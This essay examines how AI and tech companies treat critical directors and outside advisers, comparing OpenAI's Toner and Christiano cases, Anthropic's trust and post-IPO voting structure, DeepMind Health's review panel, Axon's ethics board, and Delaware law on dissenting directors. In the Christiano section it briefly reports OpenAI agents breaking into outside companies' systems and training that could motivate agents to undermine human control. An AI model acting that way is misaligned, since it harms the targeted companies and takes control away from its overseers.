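| | Toner, October 2023 | Christiano, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the board | About two years | First day |
| Whether OpenAI knew the views beforehand | It knew her earlier research, but apparently not this paper | Yes, in outline |
| What the criticism was about | The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The whole industry, including OpenAI |
| Praise for a rival | Yes, for Anthropic | None |
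| Legal exposure | An FTC investigation | Break-ins by OpenAI's agents at outside companies |
| Balance of the board | Six directors, evenly split | 11 directors, nine of them also on the commercial board |

Legal exposure does not explain why Christiano had an easier time than Toner. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other companies' systems, in attacks that Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* calls "potentially illegal". Christiano had just written that the industry's training methods could motivate agents to undermine human control, and that recent incidents supported this. A lawyer suing OpenAI could make more use of his statement than of Toner's remarks about a system card. Altman would have objected to Christiano's statement too if he had applied his 2023 standard consistently.

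The praise for Anthropic is a better explanation, since it was all that Sutskever remembered of Toner's paper. But Kolter's research counts against this explanation, because both contests ranked Anthropic's models above all others and there is no record of a complaint. People may take a ranking based on counts of successful attacks less personally than a policy researcher's comparison of two companies' behaviour.

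Surprise probably mattered more, since Toner's colleagues do not seem to have known her criticism was coming, while OpenAI chose Christiano knowing that he doubted the industry's safeguards. The balance of the board may have mattered too. Removing Toner would have broken a tie between Altman's side and the other directors, but removing Christiano would leave the same nine people in control of both boards. There are too few cases, with too many differences between them, to tell which difference was decisive.

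Christiano's early warning may also protect him less than it seems to. OpenAI accepted a director who thought the whole industry was falling short, but that doesn't mean it agreed that he could say, a year later, that it should not have released a particular model.

### The fired employees' letter to the committee

OpenAI's treatment of its staff that autumn is a reason not to read too much into Christiano's welcome. Within about a month of his statement, it fired three safety employees, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had all recently expressed alarm in public. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes some of their posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

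OpenAI attributed the firings to a "breach of trust", ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and there is no report that the company fired signatories in large numbers. This gives some support to OpenAI's denial of retaliation. But a company can make people careful without punishing everyone, and the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

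They addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, so it reached Christiano only weeks after he joined. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to Engadget, they also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. If that is true, some directors know whether the company approved of the contacts.

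Neither Christiano nor Kolter is known to have responded publicly. Directors have good reason not to discuss individual dismissals, especially ones that may lead to a lawsuit. The committee could still press OpenAI to publish clear rules on outside contacts without commenting on why the company fired anyone.

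## Anthropic's trust and its directors after the 2026 share sale

Directors of the OpenAI Foundation can probably vote a critical colleague off the board. At Anthropic, only the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the directors in four of the seven seats, and only shareholders can remove the other three.

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, set out how the trustees, the founders and the new investors would divide the votes.

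### How the trust works

Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to have five trustees who hold no financial stake in the company and have experience in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to Anthropic's description, quoted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops.

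*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trust had four members in October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chaired it. The others were Stubbs, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, left to become an Anthropic executive.

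Cuéllar's move shows a limit of the rule against financial stakes. A trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a job at the company, which would give them a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. There is no evidence that this affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee.

The trust's power over these seats comes from a single Class T share, which pays nothing. The trustees had less influence in December 2023, when they chose only one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee.

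That is still true, but it matters less than it did. Four directors are a majority of a full board, and a board can replace the chief executive. Trustees who wanted a new chief executive could appoint directors who agreed with them, although those directors would owe their duties to the company and have to decide for themselves.

In early October 2026, three people held board seats that the trust fills: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth seat was vacant. None of the three is a safety researcher, so Anthropic has had less reason than OpenAI to expect a paper like Toner's from its board.

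### The founders' votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They hold these votes through a shared company, Founder LLC, which owns one Class F share. Public investors buy Class A shares, which together carry the remaining 49.9%.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the founders' 50.1% counts in elections for the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but not for the four whom it does. Two founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of those three seats. Before the share sale, Yasmin Razavi held the third, elected by a separate class of investors.

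Each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and the majority decides. If all seven vote, four founders can settle any ordinary shareholder vote, even if every other investor disagrees. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their total share of the vote is probably higher than 50.1%.

Large business partners have less say than their investment might suggest, because the Class N shares Anthropic created mainly for them carry no general voting rights. An investor who wanted to remove a critical director would usually have to persuade the founders or the trustees.

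### Who can change the trust's powers

Under the charter in force in early October 2026, Anthropic needed the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders to turn the trust's Class T share into an ordinary share. loops found nothing in the charter that let shareholders overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker, writing after Anthropic published its prospectus, describes the structure as very hard to change without agreement from several parties.

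The trust has its own founding agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms that outsiders could not see. If shareholders have that power, it is presumably in the agreement.

After the share sale, it would matter how such a rule counts votes. If it required two-thirds of all general shareholder votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and need only about a third of the rest. If it required two-thirds of each class of shares separately, public investors could block them. Outsiders can't tell how safe the trust is from the founders without seeing the actual rule.

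What the trust can block is also uncertain. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block important company decisions. But according to NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus, the trust generally does not vote on shareholder matters apart from choosing directors. Both accounts could be right if the trust can veto only a few kinds of changes, such as those to its own rights.

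Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust loses its special share. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. That would protect the mission, but it would not give a critical director anyone independent to answer to.

### If the trust appointed the critic

To see how these rules would treat a critic, suppose the trustees fill a board seat with a university researcher who later publishes a paper arguing that Anthropic released a model before testing was complete. The paper uses only public information.

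Dario Amodei could complain, but neither he nor the other directors could dismiss the author. The founders' 50.1% would not let them do so either, since it does not apply to the trust's seats.

Delaware law may give the founders one way to seek a director's removal. Under its default rule, only the class of shares that elected a director can remove that director without cause. The rule does not clearly apply the same limit to removal *for* cause, which means serious misconduct. If the paper had revealed company secrets, the founders might argue that shareholders as a whole could vote on removal. That argument would be much weaker against a paper based on public information, and Anthropic's charter may rule it out.

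The trustees could still remove the director. If they decide by simple majority, that would take three votes, whether the trust has four members or five. A chief executive would have to persuade about as many people as Altman needed to in 2023, and could do it in private. Trustees already advise the company's leaders on major decisions, so the chief executive would have plenty of chances to raise the subject.

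Amodei would have to persuade the trustees, though, and no Anthropic executive has a vote among them. The trustees also don't gain money if the model sells well. At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman and two other employees held half the seats on the board that would have decided about Toner.

Removing the critic could also end the trust's majority on the board. If all seven seats were full, the removal would leave three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the October charter, the chief executive breaks a tie. If one of the trust's seats was already empty, as one was that month, the shareholders' directors would outnumber the trust's by three to two. The trustees could restore their majority by appointing replacements, but only if they acted quickly.

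Managers who could not get the director removed would still have other ways to apply pressure:

- They could give the director less information, for instance by leaving test results out of briefings unless someone asked for them.
- They could tell the trustees, shortly before the seat came up for reappointment, that the director was hard to work with. The trustees would not have to give a public reason for choosing somebody else.
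- They could support moving the director off the safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. A board normally chooses its own committees, so this would probably not need the trust's approval.
- They could announce in public that the director had lost the company's confidence.

Directors who criticize Anthropic are particularly exposed to pressure over committee seats because of a Nasdaq rule. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, and it exempts such companies from having an independent nominating and governance committee. According to The Standard, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Nominating committees usually recommend people for board and committee seats, so the exemption lets her help decide how much influence a critical director has.

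Whether the director needed permission to publish depends on Anthropic's policies on confidentiality, outside statements and conflicts of interest, not on these voting rules. If the director breached one of those policies, managers would have a stronger complaint to take to the trustees than the paper's effect on sales.

### If shareholders elected the critic

If the same researcher held the third shareholder seat, beside the two Amodeis, the founders could remove or protect that director, but the trustees could do neither.

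The Amodeis have two of the seven votes inside Founder LLC, so they would need two more founders to agree with them. Those four could then use the Class F share to remove the director who wrote the paper, or to elect somebody else at the next election, even if every public investor voted to keep the director. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report.

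| Who | Director appointed by the trust | Director elected by shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Can remove | Cannot remove |
| Founders acting together | Cannot remove, except perhaps for cause | Can remove |
| Public investors | Cannot remove, except perhaps for cause and with the founders | Can remove only with the founders' support |
| Other directors | Cannot remove | Cannot remove |
| Chief executive alone | Cannot remove | Cannot remove, but has one of the founders' seven votes |

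The informal pressure would be stronger too. A director in a trust seat can keep it even after losing the founders' goodwill. But the founders decide the next election for a shareholder seat, so a warning from them may work on that director even if they never carry it out.

A director who criticizes the company would be in a better position if the founders gave up control. Once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, Anthropic plans to split its board into three groups that serve three-year terms. A critic would then have up to three years before facing voters, and under Delaware's default rule, shareholders can remove directors with staggered terms only for cause. Companies adopted such boards mainly to resist hostile takeovers, and many large American companies have since abandoned them because they make directors less answerable to shareholders.

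A director in either kind of seat would find it harder than Toner did to defend a damaging paper as an act of loyalty. Unlike Toner, Anthropic's directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, which a paper that drove customers away would harm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a draft of the filing in which Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. The director could cite that warning in defense, but it covers the company's decisions, and a director's paper is not one of those.

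Because the shares are publicly listed, a paper about a bad release could also move their price and raise questions under the disclosure rules for listed companies.

### Doubts about the trust's independence and power

Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

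The founders' original choices of trustees matter less over time, because trustees choose their successors and Shah is the only one of the first five still serving. But trustees may keep choosing people much like themselves. A trustee who backed a critical director against the founders would be better evidence of independence than any appointment rule.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. The concern about investors is less convincing since the share sale, because ordinary investors cannot outvote the founders. The founders now have much of the influence that critics feared investors would have.

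Anthropic's executives have long said that their structure avoids OpenAI's problems. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024), the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled telling worried investors and customers in November 2023 that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see it happening there.

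Hadfield's argument is now stronger than Israel's, which he made when the trust chose one director in five. Four directors chosen by the trust could now vote to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the founders could not simply vote them out afterwards. But the founders could threaten to leave together and take staff with them. They did something similar when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. Trustees who own no shares might withstand that threat better than OpenAI's directors did, but they too would have to consider what the company was worth without its staff.

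Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told Boston 25 News that the real test of Anthropic's promises would come when pursuing the public benefit became costly (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The experts in that article also thought Anthropic had left itself wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. If a director and the chief executive disagreed over a critical paper, both could claim to be defending the mission, and the company's documents might not show who was right.

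The board's role in releasing models is also unclear. Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement that Anthropic's executives defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's supporters can argue that a majority of directors could order a delay anyway, but the directors could do so only if they heard about the danger in time. Without the written power that OpenAI's safety committee has, an Anthropic director would have fewer official ways to stop a bad release, and so could better justify public criticism to colleagues.

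## Outside review panels that could publish: DeepMind Health and Axon

Unlike the directors at OpenAI and Anthropic, the outside experts who reviewed DeepMind Health and advised Axon had no vote. No known rule stopped DeepMind or Axon from ending these arrangements at any time.

The outside panels at DeepMind Health and Axon had some freedom to speak publicly. DeepMind Health agreed at the start that its reviewers could talk to the press, and Axon's advisers published their objections to one of its products. Both companies responded in public, so readers can see how each treated critics it had invited in.

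### The terms DeepMind Health offered

DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, set up its health unit in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, a mobile app that alerts hospital staff when blood tests suggest acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind five years of identifiable records on 1.6 million patients to test the app. Many people worried about a Google company holding such records.

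DeepMind Health announced a panel of nine unpaid Independent Reviewers when it launched. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, chose them, and they elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as their chair. In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) said that its members had signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press "however and whenever we wish". Suleyman wrote in the same report that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing.

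The company provided £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom the reviewers could hire without its approval. The reviewers spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company agreed to increase the budget. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Huppert adds in *A New model for oversight of technology companies* that the reviewers could see anything except confidential patient data and that the company had no say in what they wrote.

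They used this freedom to hire a security firm, First Base Technologies, to examine the app, the servers and the data centre. It found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published the results. Huppert asked Microsoft Health whether it would consider a similar audit. He recalls being told that it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

### The first report and the company's reply

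The panel published its first report on 5 July 2017. The report's most important question was whether DeepMind Health had broken the law by using the Royal Free's records as it did. The lawyer the panel hired concluded that the company had only processed data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. That week, the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the law when it supplied the records.

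The panel did criticise the company on several other points:

- Its original agreement with the Royal Free was unclear, though the two had since replaced it.
- It had done too little to talk to the public, especially about its links with Google.
- It had not fully understood how complicated the problems it was tackling were.
- It had not explored how hospital managers or courts might use the app's records of how quickly staff responded to alerts.

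Some outsiders thought this was much too gentle. The panel had called for a new way to test software without exposing confidential records. *Initial comment on the Google DeepMind Independent Reviewers' report*, by the campaign group medConfidential, replied that such methods already existed and that DeepMind had used none of them. If so, the panel had blamed the system for something the company could have avoided. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data, despite their special access.

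The company publicly welcomed the report. On the day it came out, Suleyman and King (2017) thanked the panel in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* and repeated Suleyman's remark that he had wanted people who could be "angry and critical". DeepMind Health admitted in a separate response, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), that the year had "not been an easy ride".

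Over the next year, DeepMind Health also set up a user group of patients and carers, published new hospital contracts and worked on the security weaknesses. The panel thought the company's public engagement had improved most.

The company did not accept every point. It said, reasonably, that hospitals were responsible for managing infection risks from staff using phones on the wards. It also said that it had not designed Streams for managing staff performance. This answer was weaker, because the panel was concerned about what hospitals might do with the data, whatever the designers had intended.

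### The second report and the new terms

In its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) noted that DeepMind Health had not explained publicly how it would make a profit, and warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda if it stayed silent. The panel itself did not believe there was one. It also worried that hospitals might become too dependent on the company's systems to leave, though it praised the company's use of open technical standards, which would make switching easier.

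The panel's most serious question was whether DeepMind Health's promises to do more than the law required would last. Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, might order DeepMind Health to abandon them, or a new chief executive might drop them. "Could this all be ended?" the panel asked. It recommended finding ways to make public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

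The reviewers gave an example of how easily people could lose confidence in such promises. The company's website said that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening project was going to use Google's cloud storage. They thought the storage was secure, but they wanted the company to explain the promise in plain language.

King (2018), in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, again welcomed the scrutiny and wrote that the panel's "robust challenges make us better". By then DeepMind Health and the panel had agreed new terms, partly because the reviewers had said that so much unpaid work was unsustainable.

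| | First terms | Terms agreed by June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | None | £6,157 a year, with more for the chair |
| Length of appointment | One year | One year at first, with up to three suggested |
| Who chose members | Suleyman | The panel's chair and a company representative nominated them; DeepMind's head of applied AI decided |
| Non-disclosure agreement | None | None |
| Notice before publishing | None required | At least five working days, except for the annual report |

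The notice rule gave the company time to prepare a reply but no right to change the text. Toner could have given her colleagues similar warning in 2023, when no agreed rule on publishing is known to have existed. Five days also gives a company time to lobby a reviewer privately, but the reviewers accepted the rule and there is no sign that anyone abused it.

The new terms tied reviewers more closely to the company, which would now pay them and still made the final decision on who joined. This did not obviously soften their work. They asked their harder questions about Alphabet in the same report that announced the payments.

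### How the DeepMind panel ended

On 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams would join Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) said that Google's experience of building products for billions of people would help the app spread, but they did not mention the review panel. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reported that the panel would close, citing one person close to the situation. According to MacSurfer, a spokesperson said that the panel had been a structure for "DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global project.

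The timing looks bad because the panel had asked in June whether DeepMind Health's owners could undo its commitments, and five months later DeepMind Health's move into Google ended the panel.

However, there is little evidence that the criticism caused this. The company had recently agreed to pay the reviewers and had appointed three new ones, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to get rid of them, though the people who agreed those terms may not have decided on the move. Google also had an ordinary business reason to take over the product, which it wanted to sell more widely. Huppert had good reason to complain if he thought the company had punished his panel, but he writes that the panel's work ended because DeepMind Health did.

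The company's explanation is less convincing on why nobody replaced the panel, since a global health business could have had a global panel. Huppert says the research work went back to the main part of DeepMind, the applied work went to Google Health, and neither has used an equivalent approach. Managers may have been tired of criticism, but cost or a large company's usual caution about opening its files would explain the decision just as well, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

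### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an advisory AI Ethics Board of academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the board's staff, and the centre's faculty director, Barry Friedman, chaired it.

Axon had followed some of its ethics board's advice. According to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, the company announced in 2019 that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras, and it also yielded to the board on a tool for collecting data from social media.

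The Policing Project (2023) reports that Axon told the advisers in 2021 about Project ION, a Taser that could be attached to a drone or robot. The advisers spent more than a year on the idea, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In May 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need, and they began writing a public report.

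On 2 June 2022, about a week after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It had "formally begun development" of a remotely operated Taser drone to stop mass shootings, according to a press release quoted by ADN America (2022). Drones would be stationed inside schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video from the surrounding area, a use the advisers had never assessed. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, compared the drones to fire sprinklers.

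Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members*, dated 6 June 2022, they wrote that they had pleaded with Axon before the announcement to pull back, and that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings, and that the surveillance would harm already overpoliced communities.

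The nine had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time the company announced a new project without asking them. Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not, which supports this reading. The former members say the board had 12 members, although *Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) gives 13.

Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reports that Smith replied that it was "unfortunate" that they had left before Axon could address their technical questions. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that Axon also said it had meant to start a conversation. This defence has some merit, because a public announcement lets parents, teachers and police officers object to an idea that the advisers had so far discussed in private.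 But a company that wants to discuss whether to build something should not begin by announcing that it has started. Friedman pointed out that Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years, so it could easily have waited for its advisers.

According to ADN America, Axon decided to halt the project on Sunday 5 June, after the nine had resigned but a day before the date on their statement. The resignations probably contributed to the decision, but they were not the only pressure on Axon. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thanked members of the public who had protested on social media (EFF (2022)). The group was not neutral, since one of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked there, but its account is a reason not to give the advisers all the credit.

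In January 2023 the nine published their full report, which gave their reasons for the May vote for the first time. Axon was still pursuing the idea despite the halt, according to the Policing Project, and The Markup reported that Axon later bought a company that makes military drones. Smith had promised to keep seeking "diverse perspectives to challenge our thinking", a much looser commitment than the one to consult the ethics board. It is unclear whether any later advisers to Axon have had the same freedom to publish.

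### OpenAI's council on well-being

More recently, in October 2025, OpenAI named a panel of outside researchers to advise it on how ChatGPT affects people's mental health. The panel works mostly in private. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes regular meetings and check-ins and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," but does not mention any right for the panel to publish.

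The same month, Altman announced an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. When OpenAI briefed the council on it in January 2026, every member objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get past the age checks.

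OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes this to objections from staff, investors and advisors, so it is hard to say how much the council mattered. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of such conversations first, according to Android Authority. The council is not known to have published its advice, and the public learned of it from the press. If the newspaper had not found out, OpenAI could have launched the feature without users knowing that its own experts had opposed it.

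### What the right to publish secured

DeepMind had already agreed in writing that the reviewers could publish criticism, so it could disagree with them but could not plausibly complain that publishing was disloyal. Their budget probably mattered as much as this permission, because without money for lawyers and security testers they would have had much less to publish.

Huppert writes that DeepMind could not tell the reviewers about matters at the Alphabet level because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. He presumably means matters such as the plan to move the unit into Google, though he does not say whether the reviewers knew about it beforehand. Directors can usually hear such plans early because they have to keep them private. A company that wants an adviser to be fully informed and free to publish has to decide which information the adviser must keep confidential.

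Openness did not make people trust the company either. Huppert thinks the panel made only partial progress, and he partly blames journalists, who he says were used to sanitised reports and so took mild criticism as a hint of something worse. He also asks why the public should have trusted the reviewers to act on its behalf, which is a fair question, since the company had picked them.

At Axon, the members' statement cites no written right to publish, but they valued being able to inform the public, and there is no sign that the company tried to stop their report. Their difficulty was publishing in time. Axon announced its plan while they were still drafting, and their reasons for opposing the trial came out nearly eight months later. Resigning drew attention within days, but they could do it only once, and afterward they could no longer see what Axon was planning.

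Neither company is known to have pressed a panel member to retract anything or keep quiet. They had less reason to than Altman did in 2023, when Toner held one of six votes on whether he kept his job. DeepMind Health could choose which of its reviewers' recommendations to follow, and Axon could make its announcement without its panel.

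## What the law lets a director say, and whom it protects

Unlike the outside reviewers at DeepMind Health and Axon, directors owe legal duties to their organisation and have legal rights against it. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. The constitutional right to free speech gives directors little protection, because it restricts the government rather than a company's board.

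No court is known to have ruled on a case where an AI company's director published criticism of the company, so applying these rules takes some guesswork. Suppose a director publishes a paper arguing that her company released a model too early. The law treats a paper that relies entirely on public documents very differently from one that quotes unpublished safety tests she saw in a board briefing.

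### Removal without a reason

Shareholders of a Delaware company can normally remove a director without giving a reason, even if the paper she published is accurate, loyal and based entirely on public facts. If anything protects her seat, it is the difficulty of persuading whoever holds the votes. She is most exposed on a nonprofit board whose bylaws let directors remove one another, because the colleagues voting may already be annoyed about the paper.

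A director has more protection where shareholders need cause to remove her, as they usually do when directors serve staggered terms. In *Campbell v. Loew's*, a 1957 dispute at a film company, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that such a director must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The court held that a planned campaign of harassment could be cause for removal, but that a wish to take control of the company was not. One critical paper based on public facts looks much more like ordinary disagreement than harassment, though publishing secret test results would give shareholders a stronger case for removal.

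Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* summarises *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a 2026 case about the grocery chain Market Basket. Under that ruling, directors don't have to say in advance what they plan to raise at a regular board meeting, but a court may set aside a board's decision if directors obtained it through false statements. If the same rule applies to nonprofits, directors could propose removing a critic from the board at a regular meeting without telling her first, unless the bylaws require notice.

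The rule on false statements might have helped Toner if the OpenAI board had voted her out in 2023. She could have argued that Altman had won Sutskever's vote by misrepresenting McCauley's view. But the Market Basket case concerned what directors told one another about board meetings, and a court might not extend it to a private conversation.

### How far a dissenting director may go

*Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael* (Noble, 2012) gives the most useful account of what a dissenting director may do. Noble was a judge on the Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about how Delaware companies are run.

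Shocking Technologies was a California start-up developing materials to protect electronics from static electricity. Simon Michael, an investor with a seat on its board, objected in 2011 when the founder and chief executive, Lex Kosowsky, asked for 1.25 million stock options. Michael also wanted another board seat for investors like himself. In response, one of his colleagues sent him an email full of profanity, and Kosowsky threatened to contact the investors in Michael's hedge fund.

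The company was running out of cash and needed $3 million from Littelfuse, a business partner with the right to buy more shares until early December. Michael criticised the management at a shareholders' meeting he had called. He also told Littelfuse's representative privately that no other investor was likely to come forward, and urged him to use that leverage. Michael hoped that a desperate board would give him what he wanted. Littelfuse invested the $3 million anyway, and the company sued Michael for disloyalty.

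Noble ruled that Michael's private dealings with Littelfuse breached his duty of loyalty despite his good intentions. Michael had tried to hold up money the company needed to survive, and he had given confidential information to the other side in a negotiation.

Noble treated the speech to shareholders differently. Littelfuse had been considering a further investment of perhaps $10 million to $15 million, but decided against it after its representative watched the directors argue at the meeting. Noble called the lost investment an unfortunate consequence of debate and did not count it as disloyalty. He wrote that a board majority may not "muzzle" a colleague just because her views are unwelcome, and that criticising the majority's conduct is not necessarily the same as criticising the corporation and its mission.

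This weakens Altman's complaint to Toner, which was about the damage that any criticism from a director could do. By Noble's reasoning, harm to the business does not by itself make criticism disloyal. A director whose paper used only public facts would have a good defence even if the company lost some customers because of it.

That defence has limits. Noble wrote about a director's freedom to share concerns with other shareholders, but a published paper also reaches customers, competitors and regulators. He also held that a director may not take steps that would foreseeably cause the company serious harm. If a director timed a paper to wreck a funding round that the company needed to survive, a court could find that disloyal even if every fact in the paper was public. The FTC investigation that worried Altman was a real concern, but there is no evidence that Toner's paper threatened OpenAI's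 survival.

The paper with the unpublished safety tests would be much harder to defend. Noble wrote that internal disagreement does not generally allow a director to release confidential information. The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains A Director's Duty Of Loyalty* points out that the information Michael leaked was not about any wrongdoing. A director whose documents showed that her company had lied to a regulator would have a better argument than Michael did, though she would still be safer taking them to the regulator than to a journal.

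Michael lost on the question of loyalty but owed no damages, because the company could not show that his disloyal acts had cost it anything. Noble also refused to make him pay the company's legal fees, partly because a majority could use the risk of such fees to "intimidate the inconvenient and annoying director into silence."

The Court of Chancery vacated, or cancelled, the decision in May 2015, according to an update to *No damages proven for breach of fiduciary duty by director* (2012). No appeal court is known to have ruled that Noble was wrong. The update gives no reason for the cancellation, but Noble explained in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Credit Suisse Securities (USA) LLC v. West Coast Opportunity Fund, LLC* (2010) that courts generally vacate a ruling when the case becomes moot during an appeal, so that the losing side is not stuck with a judgment it never got to challenge.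 If that happened in Michael's case, the judge did not necessarily change his mind. Lawyers can still cite his reasoning, but it carries less weight than a ruling that stands.

### Asking a court to remove a critic

A company that lacks the votes to remove a director might ask a judge to do it. Shocking Technologies tried this too. In *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*, an April 2012 letter ruling from the Delaware Court of Chancery, Noble cited considerable authority that a court can remove a disloyal director only where a statute allows it. He dismissed the request without deciding whether the court had any wider power, according to Potter Anderson's *Shocking Technologies, Inc. v. Michael*.

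Section 225(c) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a company ask a court to remove a director, but only after a judgment that the director breached the duty of loyalty or a conviction for a serious crime connected with the job. The company must then bring another case and show that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

Michael would probably have kept his seat under that test, because Noble found that he had not acted mainly in bad faith. A director who wrote a sincere paper based on public facts would be safer still, because the company would be unlikely to win even the first judgment.

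In its 2026 Market Basket ruling, which is also relevant to good faith, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to whoever appointed them. A director chosen by Anthropic's trust therefore could not defend a paper by saying the trustees wanted her to publish it, and the trustees could not call the paper disloyal merely because it embarrassed them.

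### When a board may withhold information

Delaware directors have a strong right to the same information as their colleagues. The leading case on limiting that right for a dissenting director arose from a dispute at a hotel company. McLaughlin and McGovern (2019) call it the "must-read precedent".

*Kalisman, et al. v. Friedman, et al* (Laster, 2013) describes how the board of Morgans Hotel Group hid a deal from one of its directors, Jason Kalisman. Kalisman was a founding member of the company's largest shareholder, which planned to propose its own candidates for the board. The other directors began working on the deal, which would transfer a hotel in Miami Beach and a subsidiary to investors controlled by one of them. When Kalisman asked, he was told that nothing was in the works. The day before the board voted on the deal, he received 11 documents about it, totalling 385 pages.

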